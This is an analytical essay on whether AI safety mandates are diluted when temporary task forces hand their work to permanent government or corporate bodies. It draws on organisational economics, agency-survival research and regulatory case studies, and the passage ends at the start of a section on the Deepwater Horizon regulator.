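# What happens to AI safety mandates when temporary task forces hand over to permanent bodies

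## What a handoff is and how to tell whether a safety mandate has weakened

AI safety is the work of finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. Those risks range from bias and misinformation to help with making biological weapons and, at the extreme, people losing control of a system. Governments, AI companies and standards organisations often begin this work with a task force, which here means any team with one task and an end date or end product. Later they pass the work to a standing body, an organisation with no planned end and usually several tasks. A safety mandate is the duty to find or reduce AI risks, along with the scope, powers and resources for doing so. A handoff is the transfer of that mandate to the standing body, though sometimes only its products move, such as draft rules or a list of recommendations.

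A common worry is that safety gets less attention after a handoff, because an organisation with many jobs will devote fewer resources to each. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what one counts and what else was happening at the time.

### Why the work starts in task forces, and why they end

Officials use the word "taskforce" loosely. Keenan, in *A collaborative taskforce can help a government deliver its priorities*, a 2026 comment for the British think tank the Institute for Government, points out that the label has no formal definition and brings no formal powers. Organisation researchers define temporary bodies more strictly. *Temporary Organizing* (Bakker, DeFillippi and colleagues, 2016) defines a body as temporary if its founders fix its duration at the outset and permanent if they leave the end open, regardless of how long it lasts. A three-year commission with a closing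 date is therefore temporary, while an office set up without one is permanent even if a new minister abolishes it after four months.

Governments usually choose a task force for speed. According to Keenan's *Government taskforces are not a long-term solution*, the task forces that the British minister Darren Jones announced in early 2026 were attractive because they could hire more flexibly, skip certain approvals, buy things faster and talk directly to the prime minister's office. Britain had already tried this with AI in June 2023, when the government gave its new AI taskforce an initial £100 million and promised it the "agility and delegated authority" of the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured the country's covid vaccines.

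The team, soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), reported on its first 11 weeks that September. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In June, only one of the roughly 1,500 civil servants in its parent department was a frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience. By September, the researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience.

People like that are hard for a government to hire. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," the taskforce wrote in its second report, quoted by Computer Weekly. A department with dozens of missions would struggle to make that offer. The chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, also came from outside and reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The newest American example, the "Super Intelligence Force" that President Trump announced in October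 2026, also reports to the top. It answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). In companies, the equivalent is reporting to the board. OpenAI gave a new safety committee 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the board, Fortune (2024) reported.

The freedoms can be smaller than they sound. The British taskforce said it played "by the same rules as the rest of government", with the department's top official answering for its spending and the usual Treasury controls applying. That suggests much of its advantage came from the prime minister's interest, which a team cannot count on keeping.

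One reason task forces end is that ministers have limited attention. Keenan worries that under Jones's plan, each new team with direct access to the top would take some of that attention away from long-term reform. Another reason is friction with the rest of government. Officials at the centre find that a new group duplicates their work, and departments find that it ignores what they already know. A third is that staff may be on loan. The British taskforce's research director kept a post at Oxford, its first researcher had paused a doctorate, and two outside specialists were joining on secondment.

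A true task force is meant to end. Bakker and colleagues treat this expected ending as what distinguishes temporary organisations, though they add that many finish well before or after the agreed date. The need for the work often continues after the team closes. The Vaccine Taskforce closed in October 2022, but the country still needed vaccines, so supply went to the UK Health Security Agency and work on domestic manufacturing to the Office for Life Sciences, according to the UK government's *VTF objectives and membership of the steering group*. Testing AI models has even less of a natural end point, since developers keep releasing new ones.

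### Four kinds of handoff

- Conversion: the task force itself becomes permanent. In November 2023 Britain put the Frontier AI Taskforce "on a permanent footing", in the words of the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.
- Absorption: an organisation dissolves the team and gives its people or duties to a broader one. In May 2024 OpenAI ended its Superalignment team, which worked on the safety of possible future ultra-capable AI, and spread the group across its research efforts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024).
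- Relocation: an existing safety body gets a new parent. In July 2026 the British institute, by then the AI Security Institute (AISI), moved to the Cabinet Office under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.
- Closure with a report: a temporary body ends and leaves recommendations for others to carry out. The US National Security Commission on AI, whose 15 members came from nominations by Congress and the executive branch, according to NSCAI itself, published a final report and was then due to disband in October 2021, as Leishman (2021), in *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted*, reported.

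Actual handoffs are often mixtures. When the British taskforce became an institute, only its safety research and evaluations moved to the new body. Finding public-sector uses for AI and building up national capability stayed in the department (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*). The permanent body therefore had a narrower job than the temporary one, whereas the common worry assumes that the job becomes broader.

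Some of the best-known AI cases are not pure handoffs, because the first body had no fixed end date. AISI was already permanent when it moved in 2026. The US AI Safety Institute was open-ended when the commerce secretary turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and it stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. These cases are better evidence of how reorganisation affects a focused body than of what happens when a temporary body reaches its deadline and another has to take over its work.

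### The claim to test

The strongest version of the worry is that handoffs to broad standing bodies predictably dilute attention to safety. Dunlop's *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* makes this kind of argument about the British reorganisation of July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and divided its work among three departments with wider briefs. Dunlop expects focus and coordination to suffer.

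"Predictably" here means that the breadth of the receiving organisation causes the loss of safety work. If so, safety work should shrink even when the same government and the same managers stay in charge, and it should shrink more after absorption into a large organisation than after conversion. If the losses appear only where a new president or chief executive arrived with other priorities, the handoff explains little.

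The 2026 British move shows why it is not obvious in advance whether a handoff will weaken a safety mandate. AISI left a department devoted to science and technology for one with a much wider range of duties, but it also moved closer to the prime minister, which founders of task forces usually want. The new department also houses a new AI Taskforce, whose chair reports directly to the prime minister and whose remit is to "transform public services and unlock growth" (Cabinet Office, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, 2026). Being closer to the prime minister could help the institute, but it could also leave safety staff competing for the prime minister's time with a team whose job is to spread the technology.

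### Five measures of dilution

Dilution means a fall, after a handoff, in one or more of five things. Each leaves a different kind of record.

| Measure | What it tracks | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Share of effort | Safety's portion of the organisation's staff, money or computing power | Budgets and staff lists for the whole organisation, with safety listed separately |
| Absolute resources | The number of safety staff and the amount of money and computing power they have | The same budgets and lists, plus progress reports |
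| Range of risks covered | The kinds of harm that staff examine | The official remit and the published tests |
| Authority | What the body can require of developers or other agencies | Statutes, executive orders and signed agreements |
| Influence on decisions | How often its findings change what a government or company does | Delayed releases, repaired models, amended rules |

Suppose a task force of 40 people, all working on safety, becomes an agency of 400, of whom 60 work on safety. The share of staff working on safety has fallen from 100% to 15%, but their number has risen by half. A critic could correctly say that safety is now a much smaller part of the work, while the agency's director could correctly say that the country has never had more people working on it.

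The share of staff who work on safety is also the easier of the two numbers to misread. A team that works only on safety starts at 100%, so the share must fall when it joins an organisation that does other work, however committed the director is to safety. A later drop from 60 safety staff out of 400 to 40 out of 400 would be much better evidence of neglect.

The safety share also depends on which staff total is the denominator. Suppose the original forty worked in a department of 1,500, about the size of DSIT in 2023. Safety then had under 3% of the department's staff before the handoff, and the new agency's 15% would be a large increase.

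Staff numbers leave out the other three measures. Suppose the task force's forty staff had to ask companies for access to their models, while the agency can demand it by law. Authority has then increased. But if the forty studied loss of human control and the agency tests only for cyberattacks and weapons, range has narrowed. The two changes can't be measured in a common unit, so a verdict on the agency as a whole depends on which risks one thinks matter most.

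The public record is better for some measures than for others. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, published shortly before the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, gives the size of the institute's technical team, more than 30 researchers, and describes the testing software it had released. These details help measure absolute resources but not share. For the American body, the remit in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the web page that carries CAISI's newest name, covers range and authority. It directs evaluators to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and provides for voluntary agreements with developers. Influence is the hardest to document because a company that quietly repairs a model after a government test has little reason to announce it. A thin record of influence is therefore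 only weak evidence that there was none.

Arguments about whether a mandate has been diluted often go wrong because nobody has said how to measure dilution. Carvao (2025) read the renaming of the American institute as a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented it as a continuation of the institute's "core mission". These readings conflict less than they seem to, since a body can keep testing models while its leaders change the purpose of the tests. The OECD describes Britain's 2025 change from "Safety" to "Security" as a broadening of the mandate to include AI-enabled cyber threats and hostile uses of AI. The mandate may well cover more risks, but unless resources also grew, that leaves less for each of the older ones.

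Asking insiders will not settle whether a safety mandate has weakened, because a project can change substantially and still seem the same to the people working on it. *The theory of temporary organization three decades later* (Sydow, Lundin and colleagues, 2025) calls this "project plasticity". A former member's assurance that the work carried on as before is useful evidence, but it needs checking against remits and budgets from two stated dates.

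### Why a fall after a handoff may not be a fall because of it

We can't observe what would have happened without the handoff. Governments tend to create task forces when attention is at its height. The Frontier AI Taskforce, for example, wrote its first report eight weeks before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. Some of that attention would probably have faded after the summit whoever held the mandate, so comparing any successor with the peak makes it look bad. A before-and-after comparison can also hide a loss. AI has grown so fast that a task force left alone might have gone from forty people to a hundred, in which case the invented agency's staff of sixty is smaller than it would have been without the handoff.

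Research on temporary organisations offers limited help. Bakker and colleagues note that such bodies often vanish before anyone can collect data on them, and that plenty of studies follow a single case over time but few follow many. But they add that a temporary body usually has a clear beginning and end, so a researcher who is there early enough can observe all of it.

Leadership changes make handoffs even harder to interpret, because the two often happen at the same time. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team just after the team's two leaders left, but the company said that the team's integration had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). The departures may have led to the reorganisation, the reorganisation may have helped to cause the departures, or the same dispute may have led to both. Similarly, a new prime minister carried out the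 2026 British relocation, and a new administration the American renaming.

Cases are informative when only one thing changed. Britain's 2023 conversion comes close, since Rishi Sunak was prime minister and Hogarth was chair before and after. In the American renaming, by contrast, the government changed but the parent agency did not. Losses in the British case would therefore support the claim that handoffs weaken safety mandates, while losses in the American case would suggest a political cause.

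Finally, failed handoffs get more attention than successful ones. When OpenAI closed a safety team whose leaders had just left, Bloomberg and Axios both covered it on the same day. A team that moves to a new department and keeps testing models gives reporters very little to write about. Ministers who want a task force cite the famous vaccine programme, but Keenan observes that the same freedom to work outside normal systems also led to Britain's scandal over buying protective equipment in the pandemic. Anyone arguing from memory is therefore likely to compare the best task forces with the worst handoffs. A fairer test would start with a list of task forces chosen before anyone looked at how they ended, and would include the uneventful cases.

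## Why a broad organisation may neglect a task that a focused one would not

Economists, lawyers and organisation researchers have suggested several ways in which an organisation's breadth could cause safety work to shrink, mostly decades ago and without AI in mind. These explanations differ on what gets lost after a handoff and when, so the cases can help to choose between them.

### Effort follows reward

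The most precise of these explanations began as a theory of pay. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied a worker who has several tasks and an employer who can't see how much effort the worker puts into each. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

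With two tasks, the model works like this:

1. The worker chooses efforts t₁ and t₂, at a private cost C(t₁, t₂). The benefits, B(t₁, t₂), go to the employer.
2. The employer sees only a rough indicator of each effort, xᵢ = tᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is random error.
3. Pay is a fixed wage plus a reward for each indicator: w = β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂. Random error makes pay risky and workers dislike risk, so the worse the indicator, the smaller the reward that makes sense. A task with no usable indicator gets a reward of zero.
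4. The worker adds effort to each task until the reward for a little more equals the cost of a little more, or αᵢ = ∂C/∂tᵢ.

For most of the article, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that cost depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂, so an hour is equally tiring on either task. The worker will then divide time between the tasks only if α₁ and α₂ are equal. Otherwise, the worker spends all their time on the task with the higher α.

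Suppose an official has 40 hours a week. An hour spent on a visible project, such as launching a chatbot for taxpayers, earns 3 units of reward, which could be money, promotion or praise. An hour of safety work earns 2.

| Arrangement | Delivery hours | Safety hours | Official's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery earns 3, safety 2 | 40 | 0 | 120 |
| Safety's reward rises to 2.9 | 40 | 0 | 120 |
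| Safety's reward rises to 3 | Any split | Any split | 120 |
| Safety's reward rises to 3.1 | 0 | 40 | 124 |
| Delivery earns 3, safety 2, with a ten-hour minimum for safety | 30 | 10 | 110 |

The official spends no time on safety, because an hour of safety work earns 2 and an hour of delivery earns 3. Time is not divided in proportion to the rewards, which would give safety two-fifths of the week. If the reward for safety rose to 3, or the reward for delivery fell to 2, the official would have no preference and would follow instructions. A ten-hour minimum would produce exactly ten hours of safety work, and someone would have to check that they were well spent. Without a minimum, the official would do no safety work even if an hour of it were worth 20 to the country, because the reward doesn't depend on its value to the public.

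Few offices are this extreme, partly because many people care about the work itself. A researcher who values an hour of safety work at an extra 1 for its own sake is already at 3. This is one reason hiring people who care about the mission, as the British taskforce did, can protect the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this by assuming that people will do some work without extra reward. They also show that when an important task is impossible to measure, the best contract may be a flat wage. Civil servants on flat salaries may therefore avoid the problem, but only if their promotions and budgets don't depend on visible delivery.

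A task force with one job has no better-rewarded work to divert its staff. After a handoff, the permanent body does have such work, so the hours spent on safety should fall wherever the same people do both and nobody sets a minimum. Safety work that is hard to measure should lose more time than work that is easy to measure. For example, an agency can count the models it has tested, but it can't easily count progress on understanding how people might lose control of a system. This imbalance could also occur inside a task force, since some parts of a single task can be harder to measure than others.

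The model would be less credible if safety work held up for years alongside better-rewarded tasks, even though no minimum amount of safety work was required and the staff were not unusually devoted to it. It would also be less credible if cuts fell as heavily on countable tests as on open-ended research.

In the model, neglect depends on the breadth of each person's job, not the breadth of the organisation. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the tasks that are hardest to measure to one worker and the easiest to another, so that strong rewards for the easily measured tasks do not draw effort away from the rest. A large agency can do this by employing sixty people who work only on safety. The problem then moves up to the director, who must divide the budget between safety and everything else and also has superiors to impress.

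### A new duty beside an old mission

*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009) applies the multitask model to American government agencies and their directors. It concludes that agencies will do too little on goals that are hard to measure and that interfere with goals that are easier to measure. This can happen even if industry has not captured the agency and its officials sincerely share the legislature's aims. Congress can't be sure that they do, so it judges them by results it can see.

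An agency could in principle stop neglecting a goal by finding better ways to measure it, but Biber gives several reasons why it often won't. Some goals, such as scenic beauty, can't be measured at all, and others are too expensive to track. In the 1980s, one researcher put the cost of tracking one bird species in one national forest at over $1 million a year. Agencies also use a clear mission to attract staff and hire from the profession that suits it, and these people may have little interest in duties added later.

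His main example is the US Forest Service. Congress set it up around 1900 to protect water supplies and produce timber. Laws passed in 1960 and 1976 added or strengthened duties towards wildlife, recreation, soil and scenery. Timber production still kept rising through the late 1970s and the 1980s. Biologists warned in the 1970s that logging old forests threatened the spotted owl, but the service was slow to collect information about it. In a 1990 survey, the service's own employees said it concentrated heavily on timber.

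The example is complicated by politics, because congressional appropriations committees and President Reagan were pressing for more timber. The service may have been following the budgets set by Congress and the president at the expense of its statutory duties. Biber acknowledges this but argues that the foresters' training and outlook also mattered, since political pressure for timber does not fully explain why the service failed to gather facts about wildlife. That seems right, though we can't tell from this case how much each cause contributed to the neglect.

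This reasoning implies that, at a handoff, the receiving organisation's first mission matters more than its size. A standards agency full of measurement scientists is likely to be fairly good at testing models but worse at handling dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure. A department that exists to spread technology is likely to be bad at both, at least where tests delay launches. The prediction would be wrong if receiving bodies regularly developed good measures of safety without outside pressure, or if safety did no worse in bodies with a competing mission than in bodies without one.

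Conflicting duties are often suspected of causing regulatory disasters. According to a review published by the Cato Institute, Christopher Carrigan's *Structured to Fail* examines three cases, including Japan's nuclear safety agency, which had to both promote and oversee the industry.

### Which problems reach the meeting

A safety team can keep its staff and budget and still lose its influence, which the multitask model does little to explain. Ocasio (1997) offers an explanation in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*. Decision-makers can attend to only a few problems and possible answers at a time, and they act on those. Which ones they notice depends on their situation, which the organisation creates through its meetings, reports, job titles and rules about who takes part.

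According to Ocasio, a committee that meets in a factory is more likely to think about manufacturing than one that meets at headquarters. The length of the agenda determines how many problems come up and how long anyone spends on them. Participants bring their own interests and knowledge, so changing who attends can change the decision. Ocasio also expects firms to favour answers that use the skills and routines they already have.

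Suppose a task force's chair sees the prime minister every week. After the handoff, the same findings go into a departmental report that the prime minister's staff summarise every three months. The team's influence on decisions should fall, even though nothing has been cut. It should last if the team keeps a regular seat at the meetings where leaders approve budgets or releases. It would count against this explanation if teams that lost such a seat changed decisions as often as before, or if teams that gained one were still ignored.

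Breadth alone doesn't make an organisation neglect a task. Ocasio describes how Microsoft, a large company with many products, responded quickly when Netscape took an early lead in internet software. Bill Gates had defined the company's greatest challenge as exploiting the next big shift in computing, so Netscape looked like the kind of threat that mattered. Leaders who see AI accidents the same way could probably redirect a large department too. This evidence is only suggestive, because Ocasio presents a framework built from earlier research, and some of its most direct experimental support comes from studies of when people drop litter, a very different setting from a cabinet committee.

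### Attention that would have faded anyway

The public also has limited attention. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described a cycle through which many American domestic problems pass:

1. Experts worry about a problem that most people ignore.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which becomes enthusiastic about solving it quickly.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost and who benefits from the present arrangements.
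4. Interest declines as some people get discouraged, others feel threatened and others get bored.
5. The problem enters a long twilight, with occasional revivals.

The issue-attention cycle would explain why a permanent body struggles to take over from a task force set up at the height of attention, since it would inherit the work as interest cools, however the handoff is managed. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested the idea on American government organisations and found that their activity peaked at the same time as public concern or just afterwards.

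But the cycle also favours standing bodies in some ways. Downs thought institutions founded during the enthusiasm "almost always persist", and that a problem that has been through the cycle gets more attention on average than one the public has yet to discover. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, created for President Johnson's War on Poverty. In 1972 it still existed and many of its programmes had done well, though with far less money than a decisive reduction in poverty would have needed. A permanent safety institute might similarly survive the loss of interest and keep working at a lower level, whereas a task force whose term ended while interest was low might have no successor.

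Comparing teams over the same months would help separate the effect of the handoff from that of fading interest. If a team that moved lost staff while a similar team that stayed did not, fading interest is a poor explanation for the loss. It is an equally poor explanation for a fall in safety budgets while public concern is rising.

AI may also fit Downs's cycle poorly. He thought the cycle applied to problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and are no longer exciting. Powerful companies do benefit from AI, but a catastrophe could hurt almost everyone, and new models and accidents keep making news.

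### Who has drifted

Neglect can come from politicians too, not just from officials, its main source, or a bored public. Politicians can change their minds or lose office to people who never shared their aims. In *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, McCubbins, Noll and colleagues (1989) treated the design of an agency as a bargain among legislators and the president, who fix its structure and procedures in advance because each will later be tempted to push it away from what they agreed.

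Horn and Shepsle's commentary on that article helped to separate two ways in which policy can move away from such a bargain. In bureaucratic drift, officials pursue something other than what the politicians who gave them the task wanted. In what political scientists now call coalitional drift, new politicians take over and give the officials different orders, which the officials may follow faithfully. Moving an institute's staff from safety tests to promoting AI would be bureaucratic drift if the institute did it against its minister's wishes, and coalitional drift if a new minister ordered it.

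Ministers who worry that officials will neglect the duty will want frequent reports, deadlines and the power to replace the institute's head. The next minister inherits these powers and may use them to end the work. Ministers more concerned about that risk will prefer to fix the duty in law and make the head hard to dismiss, but this gives them less control over officials who neglect the duty.

*A Race for the Regs* (MacDonald and McGrath, 2019) describes a dilemma Congress faces when it delegates to agencies. When one party holds both Congress and the presidency, its legislators have reason to give agencies wide discretion because they worry less about the president steering them off course. But when that period ends, the other party can use the same discretion. A statutory deadline can partly solve this, since an agency that must write its rules quickly is more likely to finish while the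 law's supporters are still in power.

The timing of drift can help show whether officials or politicians caused it. If safety work shrinks slowly while the ministers and their instructions stay the same, officials are the more likely cause. A new remit a few months after an election suggests that politicians are responsible. The Forest Service shows that the two can be hard to tell apart, because the same legislature may write a duty into law and then fund the agency to do something else.

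Most arguments about broad organisations concern bureaucratic drift. Keeping safety work in a small separate body may guard against drift, but it doesn't protect the body from a hostile government, and may even make the work easier to find and shut down.

### The case for putting safety inside

Defenders of integration can point out that, unlike a task force, a standing body usually has a continuing budget, lawyers, buildings and powers that a legislature has already granted. It also routinely takes part in decisions. Even with an excellent report and a sympathetic prime minister, a task force may depend on a department to write a rule or a company to delay a release.

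Biber's study of American agencies supports this worry about separation. One common arrangement lets a specialist agency comment on another agency's plans, much as a lobbyist would. The comments have little or no legal force, so their effect depends on how persuasive or politically awkward they are. A separate AI safety team that can only publish its findings is in the same position, and its members may spend all their time on safety without changing what anyone builds.

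Separation can also be impractical. Biber writes that it would be "just plain silly" to have different agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same piece of land. They would need constant coordination, and a new body set up to coordinate them would face all the conflicts that separation was meant to remove. The same may be true of safety in an AI company. If the choice of training data affects both how useful a model is and how dangerous it is, a separate safety team will get involved only after the important decision has been made.

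The multitask model also offers an argument for integration, because tasks need not compete. If delivery can be measured and safety cannot, the best reward for delivery rises and falls with B₁ − B₂(C₁₂/C₂₂). B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on delivery and safety respectively. C₁₂ is how much harder an extra hour on one task makes an extra hour on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly safety work gets harder as more time goes into it. If the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the employer should reward delivery less. If each makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and a stronger reward for delivery also produces more safety.

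Engineers who understand a model well enough to improve it may also find it easier to spot its faults, but the two tasks may not always help each other. Further tests for a rare catastrophe, for example, may delay a launch without helping to sell anything. Holmstrom and Milgrom qualify their advice to separate tasks, noting that quality and output can't always be split between workers and that their main model leaves out tasks that help each other.

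Governments have sometimes deliberately spread a duty across broad agencies. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 required every US federal agency to study the environmental effects of its major actions before going ahead. By 2002, Biber reports, agencies were producing about 500 full impact statements and 50,000 shorter assessments a year. A small environmental task force could not have reviewed so many decisions. But the number of documents is an easily counted output that can rise without any improvement in the decisions, so these figures show only how widely the duty was applied.

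Integration can also address the attention problem. Safety staff who attend ordinary product or policy meetings can raise a danger while a plan is still easy to change. They learn what their colleagues are trying to do, which makes them harder to dismiss as outsiders. However, those colleagues may come to control the safety staff's promotions.

### When each side should be right

Giving safety to a separate team should work better when safety work competes with the main job for the same hours, its results are hard to see, and leaders gain more from delivering the main job than from safety. Under those conditions, a broad body will neglect safety unless somebody sets a minimum for safety work or changes the rewards. The separate team also needs some power over decisions, because otherwise separation may protect the effort spent on safety but reduce the team's influence.

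Integration should work better when safety and delivery support each other, or when the important safety choices are part of the main work and can't wait for an outside review. It also requires leaders who are willing to reward people for finding problems, including ones that delay a launch. Including safety staff in meetings achieves much less if everyone there knows the launch date is fixed.

Many arrangements lie between these two. An organisation can absorb a safety team but keep its members in jobs devoted to safety, which the multitask model supports, and give them a regular place in release decisions, which Ocasio's account supports. Dissolving the team and spreading its members among product groups is much riskier, because each person then has to weigh safety against the group's other work. The staff count on the day of the handoff can be the same in both cases.

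A separate body can also have the power to block another's plans. Biber gives the example of the Endangered Species Act, under which federal agencies must consult wildlife officials about actions that might drive a species to extinction, and private citizens can sue to enforce the duty. Many observers credit lawsuits under that act with changing the Forest Service after its own statutes had failed to. However, litigation and delay can cancel out the benefits of the review. For AI, the power to block would probably make most sense where a mistake would do great harm and the organisation making the decision has strong reasons to hurry.

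## What happened to focused bodies outside AI

The first government bodies for AI safety date from 2023, so it is too early to know how a decade inside a larger organisation changes their mandates. Political scientists have studied other public bodies with much longer records, counting how many survive and comparing regulators that have one job with regulators that have several.

### How long agencies last

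Herbert Kaufman made the first serious count of agency deaths in his 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* He listed the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 and checked which still existed in 1973. Only 27, about 15%, had gone. Some later writers compare the 27 deaths with a total of 421 agencies, but that total includes agencies founded after 1923, which had less time to die.

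Kaufman's two snapshots missed every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. As Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) point out in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, he admitted that his sample leaned heavily towards continuity. This is a serious gap for studying task forces, because short-lived bodies are the most likely to be missed.

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) tracks the agencies that the American government created between 1946 and 1997. Of these 426 agencies, 251 (59%) had ended by the close of 1997, though the article gives the share as 62%. Lewis left out purely advisory commissions, so the figures don't cover bodies like the National Security Commission on AI.

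His main interest was in why agencies end. He estimated how various conditions change an agency's hazard rate, meaning its chance of ending in a given year if it has lasted until then:

- A president from a different party than the one in office at the agency's creation raises the hazard by about 67%.
- The hazard is about twice as high when one party holds both the presidency and Congress as when the parties share them.
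- A complete switch, from one party controlling everything to the other party controlling everything, more than triples it. Agencies that go through this are about 20% less likely to reach their tenth birthday.

The coefficient in Lewis's main model implies that agencies designed to be temporary faced about 3.7 times the termination hazard of other agencies. The political effects remained when he removed the temporary agencies from the sample.

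In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) used the same data to ask at what age an agency is most at risk of ending. They excluded explicitly temporary bodies, which left 398 agencies, of which 227 (57%) had ended. They found that the risk starts low, peaks at about five years and then mostly declines, whereas Anthony Downs had argued in 1967 that a bureau gets safer as it gets older.

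They attribute this to learning. Politicians hear about most agencies only when something goes wrong, which is rare, and closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo, so it makes sense to wait for a few failures before acting. The peak remained after they controlled for changes of party, which counts against the alternative explanation that the coalition behind a new agency simply takes a few years to lose power. They also found that agencies were less likely to be closed when the government was running a large deficit. Politicians often justify closures as savings, but a closure costs money in the short run. If AI bodies follow the same pattern, the British and American institutes, both founded in late 2023, have not yet reached the age at which closure is most likely.

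Changes of government don't fully explain why New Deal agencies ended. Boin and colleagues traced 63 organisations that the US government created between 1933 and 1936, during President Roosevelt's first term. Only 16 still existed in 2007, and about half had lasted no more than 12 years. Of those that ended, 83% did so under a Democratic president and a Democratic Congress, the party that had created them. Eight were relief organisations for the Depression, which lasted eight years on average, against 31 for the rest. The most likely reason is that the Depression passed and war followed. Lewis also found that agencies were much more likely to end in wartime, when presidents reorganise them to mobilise.

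Eleven of the New Deal bodies had a sunset clause, a provision that closes a body on a set date unless legislators renew it, but they still lasted nearly 22 years on average.

Survival rates from different countries are hard to compare because researchers define the end of an agency differently. In West Germany and then reunited Germany, 22 of 140 federal agencies ended between 1949 and 2006, according to Glor (2013), in *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?* James and colleagues counted 109 endings among 153 British executive agencies in 23 years. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, suspect that the definition behind the British count inflates the total. Some researchers count a new name or a merger as an ending, while others count only bodies that disappear altogether. Researchers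 interested in political control tend to choose the broader definitions, and so find more endings.

### When the body and the task part company

Lewis counted an agency as ended if the government eliminated it along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. He did not count a change of name alone, or a move intact into a larger organisation. By that rule, neither the 2025 renaming of the American AI institute nor the 2026 transfer of AISI to the Cabinet Office counts as an ending. A researcher using his method in 2027 would record both bodies as surviving, whatever had happened to their work.

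A body's task also often continues after the body is abolished. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry out the remaining duties. The same Congress ended two science agencies in the Interior Department. Most of the staff and functions of the National Biological Service went to the US Geological Survey, whereas the Bureau of Mines lost its staff and most of its functions, a difference that a table of abolished agencies would not show.

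Peters and Hogwood examined 2,245 organisational changes in the American federal government between 1933 and 1982, and their study gives the best indication of how common each outcome is. In Glor's summary, 14% of the changes were outright terminations and 49% were successions, in which another organisation replaced the old one. Successions were therefore about three and a half times as common as terminations.

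A body that takes over another's functions may not do the work in the same way. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower's agriculture secretary closed the Bureau of Agricultural Economics and gave its functions to two other services in the department. Lewis explains that the bureau had made cotton price predictions that some members of Congress disliked, and that its community survey in Mississippi had angered Southern conservatives. The economic work continued on paper, but that doesn't show that its new managers would have published another unwelcome forecast. Willingness to publish unwelcome findings is what matters for a safety institute, because its tests may embarrass a company or a minister.

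Carpenter and Lewis acknowledge that budget cuts can also leave an agency "effectively dead" while it still legally exists. They left such cases out of their analysis, partly because they thought them rare and formal closure often follows. That is reasonable in a study of survival, but these agencies are the clearest examples of dilution. These studies therefore provide good evidence that political turnover threatens organisations, but very little evidence about whether a handoff weakens the task.

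### Regulators with more than one job

Christopher Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* (2017) comes closer to the question because it compares performance instead of survival. It begins with the argument over the US Federal Reserve after the financial crisis. Critics blamed the Fed for the failure of large banks it supervised, while defenders replied that supervising banks gave it information it needed to set monetary policy.

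To test whether such combinations do worse in general, Carrigan used the scores that the White House budget office gave nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. He matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies and calculated each agency's average score from 0 to 100. According to the Cato Institute review, regulators that also had a non-regulatory job scored 32% lower than other regulators and 17% lower than agencies that did not regulate at all.

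Those large differences support the common worry. But the executive branch was rating its own agencies, and legislators may give combined mandates to agencies whose jobs are already unusually hard. The scores also cover everything an agency does, so a low score reflects dilution of a safety mandate only if regulation was neglected in favor of the other mission. It could also mean that the other mission was neglected in favor of regulation, or that both suffered.

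Carrigan also looked at why agencies with several purposes performed poorly, and found that their staff were less likely to know how their work related to the agency's goals. In the multitask model, workers instead know which task is better rewarded and neglect the other. Confusion is at least easier for a manager to fix than deliberate neglect. In its review of the book, the GW Regulatory Studies Center adds that Carrigan did not find confusion to be the only cause of poor performance, or necessarily the most important one.

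He also did not conclude that governments should split such agencies up. In his earlier dissertation, *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan (2012) argued that a combined agency can still do better than two separate ones if the tasks need a lot of coordination. Managers can keep the groups apart inside one agency, which reduces conflict but makes cooperation harder. In *Structuring Regulators*, Carrigan and Poole (2015) similarly argue that factors outside the organisation chart can strengthen or undo what the legislature intended, including how near the divisions sit to one another, whether their staff come from the same professions and how far they share systems.

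### The regulator behind Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven people and started an oil spill that lasted 87 days. The regulator, the US Interior Department's Minerals Management Service, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and enforced safety rules.

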